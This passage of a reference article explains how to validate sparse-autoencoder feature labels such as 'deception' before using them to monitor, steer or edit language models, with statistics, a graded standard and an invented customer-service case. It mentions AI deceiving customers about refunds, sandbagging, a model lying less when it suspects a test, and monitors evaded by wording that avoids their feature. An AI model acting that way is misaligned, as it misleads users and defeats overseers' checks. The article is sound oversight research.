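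Much of the disagreement disappears once people specify how the label will be used. During an investigation, a wrong label wastes a few hours. In a steering experiment, it leads to a false conclusion about the model. In a deployed product, it may do no harm if the team relies only on what it has tested. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that discovery scores are useful for finding candidates, but that a claim about a particular intervention needs evidence about that intervention. People still disagree about how far a team can extrapolate from its tests. A causally validated label helps with extrapolation but doesn't settle that question, and *Causality is Key* itself cautions that interventions don't necessarily allow researchers to predict a model's behaviour.

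### Published procedures

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, proposes five stages:

1. **Probe design.** Write down the hypothesis and what would count as success or failure before collecting data.
2. **Feature extraction.** Find candidate features, and treat them only as candidates.
3. **Causal validation.** Ablate, patch or steer to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.
4. **Robustness testing.** Repeat the tests on reworded and unfamiliar prompts.
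5. **Deployment integration.** Measure misses and false alarms, and combine the feature with other safeguards.

Munigety tried the procedure on GPT-2 small, using the task in which the model must finish a sentence with the right one of two names. For each of 16 names, a small SAE had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much weaker when it was the wrong one. Ablating such a feature reduced the model's preference for its name by about 0.7, compared with a normal preference of about 3.7. With fifteen of them ablated together, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts. Among the ten features tested in detail, the more selective ones tended to have smaller causal effects (correlation −0.56).

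In the robustness stage, Munigety reworded the sentences. The features still detected their names perfectly, but the average effect of ablating the features fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A team that checked only detection would have missed this drop. Munigety therefore recommends measuring robustness separately for monitoring and for intervention.

The last stage estimates the cost of errors, assuming that each missed error costs $50, each false alarm costs $0.42, and errors occur in 2% of queries. Under these assumptions, the best monitor reduced the expected cost per 1,000 queries from $1,000 to about $9. The method is worth copying, but the figure is too optimistic because the negative examples in the calibration test did not contain the name at all, which made detection easy. A deception monitor would have to distinguish lies from honest conversations about lying. The experiment also covers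 only one small model and one sentence template.

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework from 2026, grades the evidence instead of prescribing steps. Its *Verdicts* page describes five levels:

| Level | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A testable claim and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Ablation changes the behaviour more than a random control of matched size does |
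| Mechanistically supported | The component is also sufficient for the behaviour and has little effect on others |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree |
| Validated | A complete account within a stated scope, with a new prediction confirmed |

A claim's level can be no higher than its weakest kind of evidence allows, and new results can lower it. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features places them as a class between the two lowest levels. It gives "deception" as an example of a label that rests on circular evidence. It would count against the label if steering failed to increase deception, or if a second SAE trained from a different random starting point had no similar feature. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also marks SAEs as failing on reproducibility.

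The framework is still a draft, and another of its pages lists the levels in a different order. It also uses the same levels for every purpose, even though a monitor could work well with a feature that is only "proposed". A feature rated "mechanistically supported" could still stop working after the next model update.

Strict procedures reject many hypotheses, but some can pass. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) tested 15 hypotheses about small recurrent networks, each against a threshold fixed in advance, and 13 failed. One of the two that passed predicted the behaviour of 300 new networks with an AUROC of 0.97.

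### Testing a hundred features

Suppose a team steers with 100 features that have no effect on lying, and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. It should expect five false positives (100 × 0.05), and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.4%. If the team also tests ten features that do affect lying and detects eight of them, it should expect 13 apparent successes, of which five are false.

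The simplest remedy is to retest the successes on new prompts. On average, only 0.25 of the five false positives would pass a second time. The team could also divide the 5% threshold by the number of features and accept only results below 0.05%. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, but it misses features with modest effects. A compromise is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted features.

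*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs to estimate how many high-scoring features are false discoveries. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that preserves its correlations with the other features but adds no information about the outcome. A classifier is trained on the real features and their copies, and each feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight. An uninformative feature is equally likely to score above or below zero, so the number of large negative scores shows roughly how many of the large positive scores are due to chance. If 100 features score above 0.2 and seven score below −0.2, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 7) / 100, or 8%.

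Enkhbayar used knockoffs to test 512 highly active features from Pythia-70M on sentences from film reviews. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 features passed as related to sentiment. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious, but a real feature can also fail because the sample is too small or because a near-duplicate received its weight. The guarantee on the false discovery rate depends on a good model of how the features vary together, and Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which is a rough fit for features that are usually zero. Most importantly, knockoffs test association, so the 129 features are better candidates for steering, but whether steering with them works is still untested.

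In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera controls the false discovery rate for ablation instead. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, 6 of 89 candidates passed at a 5% target, while knockoffs found none on the same data. Five of the six had published interpretations that fitted the task. Testing features by ablation is closer to what a safety team needs, but as Guo and colleagues point out, it doesn't test the effect of other interventions, such as steering.

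### Stopping early and ruling out rare failures

Ordinary significance tests assume that the team chose the number of trials in advance. A team that checks after every batch and stops as soon as the result looks good will get more false positives than it thinks.

Khera's method avoids this with a running bet called an e-process. The team starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the hypothesis that suppressing the "deception" feature works no better than suppressing a random one. It compares pairs of answers, one from each intervention, and keeps only the pairs in which exactly one answer is a lie. The money grows by 50% when suppressing the "deception" feature produced the honest answer and shrinks by 50% when it didn't. If the hypothesis is true, the money should grow in at most half of these pairs, so the bet can't make a profit on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at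 most 1 in 20. Eight wins in a row would turn $1 into $25.63, so the team could stop there and keep its 5% error rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds even if the auditor chooses each test case based on earlier results.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies similar methods to the size of an effect. The team must first state which prompts and which interventions its claim covers, because an average over mild interventions is a different claim from an average over severe ones. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple formula then gives the number of trials needed for a margin of error ε at 95% confidence:

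n ≥ ln(40) / (2ε²)

A margin of 5 percentage points needs 738 trials, and a margin of 1 point needs 18,445. If the team checks the result after every trial, the simplest valid method widens the 5-point margin to about 11 points. A method based on betting needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials in Asiaee's experiments. The team may also concentrate its trials on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as it reweights the results to match the original claim.

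Many safety tests end with no failures at all, which is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n:

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures in a million conversations. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Thirty answers to each of ten prompts are not 300 independent trials, because a weakness in one prompt affects all thirty of its answers.

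### A graded standard

The following standard is this reference's own proposal. It asks for different evidence for each use of a label, and the team sets its pass marks before it sees any results:

| Test | Monitoring | Steering during tests | Steering for users | Lasting edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on held-out examples | Yes | Yes | If the team relies on the label | If the team relies on the label |
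| Steering in both directions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dose-response curve | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ablation | No | Yes | Optional | Yes |
| Matched controls | A probe on raw activations | Random and dense | Random and dense | Random and dense |
| Coherence and capability checks | No | Yes | Yes, including refusals | Yes, on the edited model |
| Realistic and adversarial prompts | Both | Realistic | Both | Both |
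| Retest after each model update | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Way to reverse the change | No change to reverse | Steering ends with the test | Off switch | Saved original weights |

Monitoring needs a demanding detection test but no steering tests, because the team isn't changing the model. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, point out that a feature's top examples don't show how reliably it is active on similar text, so the test has to start from new examples of the behaviour. The test also needs near misses, because *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* finds that labels tend to be too broad and that closely related negative examples are better at exposing this. For "deception", near misses include fiction about liars, sarcasm and warnings about fraud.

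Steering during tests relies on the label more than any other use does. If a team suppresses "deception" and concludes that the model had been lying deliberately, that conclusion is only as reliable as the label. The standard therefore requires evidence from detection, ablation and steering, even though no user is at risk. A team that also claims the model has its own concept of deception should check that a second SAE finds the same feature.

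Under this standard, a team may steer a deployed model with a feature whose label is doubtful if tests show an improvement and the team stops using the label. It should refer to the feature by number, claim only the measured effect, and stay within the tested strengths. The team must still test steering in both directions, because a feature that reduces a behaviour whether it is turned up or down is likely to be unpredictable at untested strengths.

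A lasting edit requires all the evidence needed for steering a model that serves users, plus an ablation test. The developer must repeat the tests on the edited model, because tracing where a model stores a fact did not show where to edit it. The developer must also train the edited model a little further to check whether the old behaviour returns. If the developer has saved the original weights, it can undo the edit on its own servers, but not in copies that other people have already downloaded.

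### One "deception" feature, from monitor to edit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company runs a customer-service assistant that sometimes tells customers it has issued a refund when its own records show that it hasn't. The company searches 100 features with labels about dishonesty, retests the promising ones on new prompts, and keeps one labelled "deception".

It first considers the feature as a monitor. People read 2,000 conversations that played no part in the search. The feature flags 150 of the 200 deceptive conversations (75%), 120 of 600 honest conversations about deception (20%), and 12 of 1,200 other honest ones (1%). In real use, deception is much rarer than in this sample:

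| Kind of conversation | Number per 100,000 | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| Honest, but about deception | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| Other honest conversations | 97,900 | 1% | 979 |

Reviewers using the feature would read about 19 conversations for each deceptive one they found, which is within the company's limit of 25, so the feature passes. But a probe on the raw activations finds 80 of the 100 deceptive conversations, and reviewers would read about 10 conversations for each one found. When testers try to provoke lies that look innocent, the feature's detection rate drops to 40%. The company makes the probe its main monitor and keeps the feature as a second signal.

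Next, the company wants to know whether the feature helps to produce the false claims. It writes 500 tempting scenarios and steers at several strengths, expressed as multiples of the feature's normal maximum. It does the same with 50 random features of similar activity and with a dense direction computed from examples of lying:

| Strength | False claims, "deception" | False claims, random features (average) | Incoherent answers, "deception" | Maths accuracy, "deception" |
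|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3% | 14% | 12% | 61% |
| −1 | 8% | 19% | 1% | 79% |
| −0.5 | 13% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 81% |
| +1 | 31% | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| +2 | 18% | 15% | 15% | 58% |

Between −1 and +1, false claims rise steadily with steering strength, and none of the random features has nearly as large an effect. Outside that range the text begins to break down, so the low rate of false claims at −2 doesn't show that steering worked. Ablating the feature reduces false claims from 20% to 16%, so the model normally uses the feature but also has other ways to produce the claims. This evidence is enough to use the label in experiments at strengths between −1 and +1 on scenarios like these.

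Steering for customers at −1 looks attractive, since it cuts false claims by more than half. The dense direction does about as well, at 7%. But the side-effect tests find a problem. The assistant must also keep other customers' details private. Testers who try to extract those details get them in none of 500 attempts without steering and in 45 of 500 at −1. The feature apparently helps the model to withhold information as well as to misstate it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests a specificity score, which divides the effect on the target by the sum of all the effects measured:

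12 / (12 + 9 + 2) = 0.52

False claims fell by 12 percentage points, but leaks rose by 9 points and maths accuracy fell by 2. Only just over half of the total measured change was intended. The company's limit for leaks was 1%, so the feature fails at −1.

The company then considers a strength of −0.5. Because it chose this strength after seeing the results, it has to test it on new prompts. The assistant leaks nothing in 300 new attempts, each from a different tester's script, which puts the upper bound on the leak rate just under the 1% limit. The feature passes at −0.5, with an off switch and a retest for every new version of the model. The benefit to customers is smaller than in the first results, since false claims fall only to 13%.

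Finally, the company removes the feature's direction from a copy of the weights. False claims fall to 14% on the 500 scenarios but climb back to 19% after a short round of ordinary training on customer conversations. The edit fails, and the company keeps the original weights.

### Which test would have caught which failure

Most of the failures in earlier sections would have shown up in at least one of these tests:

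| Failure | Test that would have exposed it |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2's "deception" features were inactive during most lies in the hidden-role game | Detection on the model's own lies |
| Amplifying "gender bias awareness" increased gender bias | Steering in both directions |
| Both suppressing and amplifying "AI self-disclaimer" reduced disclaimers | Dose-response curve on both sides of zero |
| Amplifying "unsafe and risky code" made Claude refuse the task | Steering in both directions, with someone reading the answers |
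| A feature for Japanese emoticons weakened sandbagging | Random control |
| The unknown-name feature made Gemma decline only at abnormal strengths | Dose-response curve that includes the normal range |
| Ablating 200 uncertainty features made a Qwen model invent more answers | Reading the answers |
| A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini nearly halved its general-knowledge score | Capability checks |
| An SAE edit seemed more efficient than dense steering spread over all layers | Dense control at the same layer |
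| Steering with "peaceful" made Claude more destructive | Realistic agent sessions |
| Misalignment returned when protected training went on for longer | Retest after further training |

The tests can't easily replace one another. The 200 uncertainty features, for example, would have passed a random control.

### What the standard costs

In the example, the steering experiment tests 52 directions (the feature, 50 random features and the dense direction) at five strengths on 500 scenarios, which requires 130,000 answers. That is practical for a company that serves a model at scale, but less so for an academic group. The company can avoid generating most of these answers by testing the random features only at the strength it plans to use.

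The human work is harder to reduce. Reading 2,000 conversations at five minutes each takes about 167 hours, and someone has to find 200 real cases of deception first. Each model update means repeating part of this work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that its five-part evaluation could take too many resources for large studies. Munigety's experiments took about twenty minutes on an ordinary processor, but they used GPT-2 small and prompts with known answers.

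The work these tests require is a reason to try simpler methods first. A system prompt also needs capability and adversarial tests, but it doesn't need comparisons with random features and a dense control, or a check on the label. Prompting has often steered models better than SAE features have. A feature is worth testing to the full standard only when it offers something that a prompt or a probe doesn't.

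### What could still slip through

The standard is most likely to miss rare failures. If a steered model leaks private data once in 10,000 conversations, a test with 300 prompts has a 97% chance of finding no leaks. Adversarial testing makes detection more likely only if the testers think of an attack that triggers the failure. Once a monitor is in use, people can also search for wording that avoids activating its feature.

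The tests can only measure deception that someone knows how to check. In the example, the company's records show whether it issued a refund. A model can also mislead a customer with true statements, by mentioning the refund policy but not the exception that applies. If a different mechanism produces that kind of deception, the feature could pass every test and still have no effect on that deception.

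A model that recognises the tests, as Claude sometimes does, could also invalidate them. If it lies less when it suspects a test, the team has fewer lies on which to test its steering and its monitor. Scenarios taken from real sessions reduce this problem, but the team can't be sure that the model treats them as real.

The pass marks are also a matter of judgement. The survey notes that they may have no theoretical basis, and a team under pressure can choose lenient ones or keep testing new features until one passes. Registering the marks in advance helps only if people outside the team can see both the marks and the failed attempts. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a public platform where researchers would post replications and partial results, and a system for tracking which arguments a claim depends on. Every team still relying on a "deception" feature could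 then be told if a later study found that it had stopped working.
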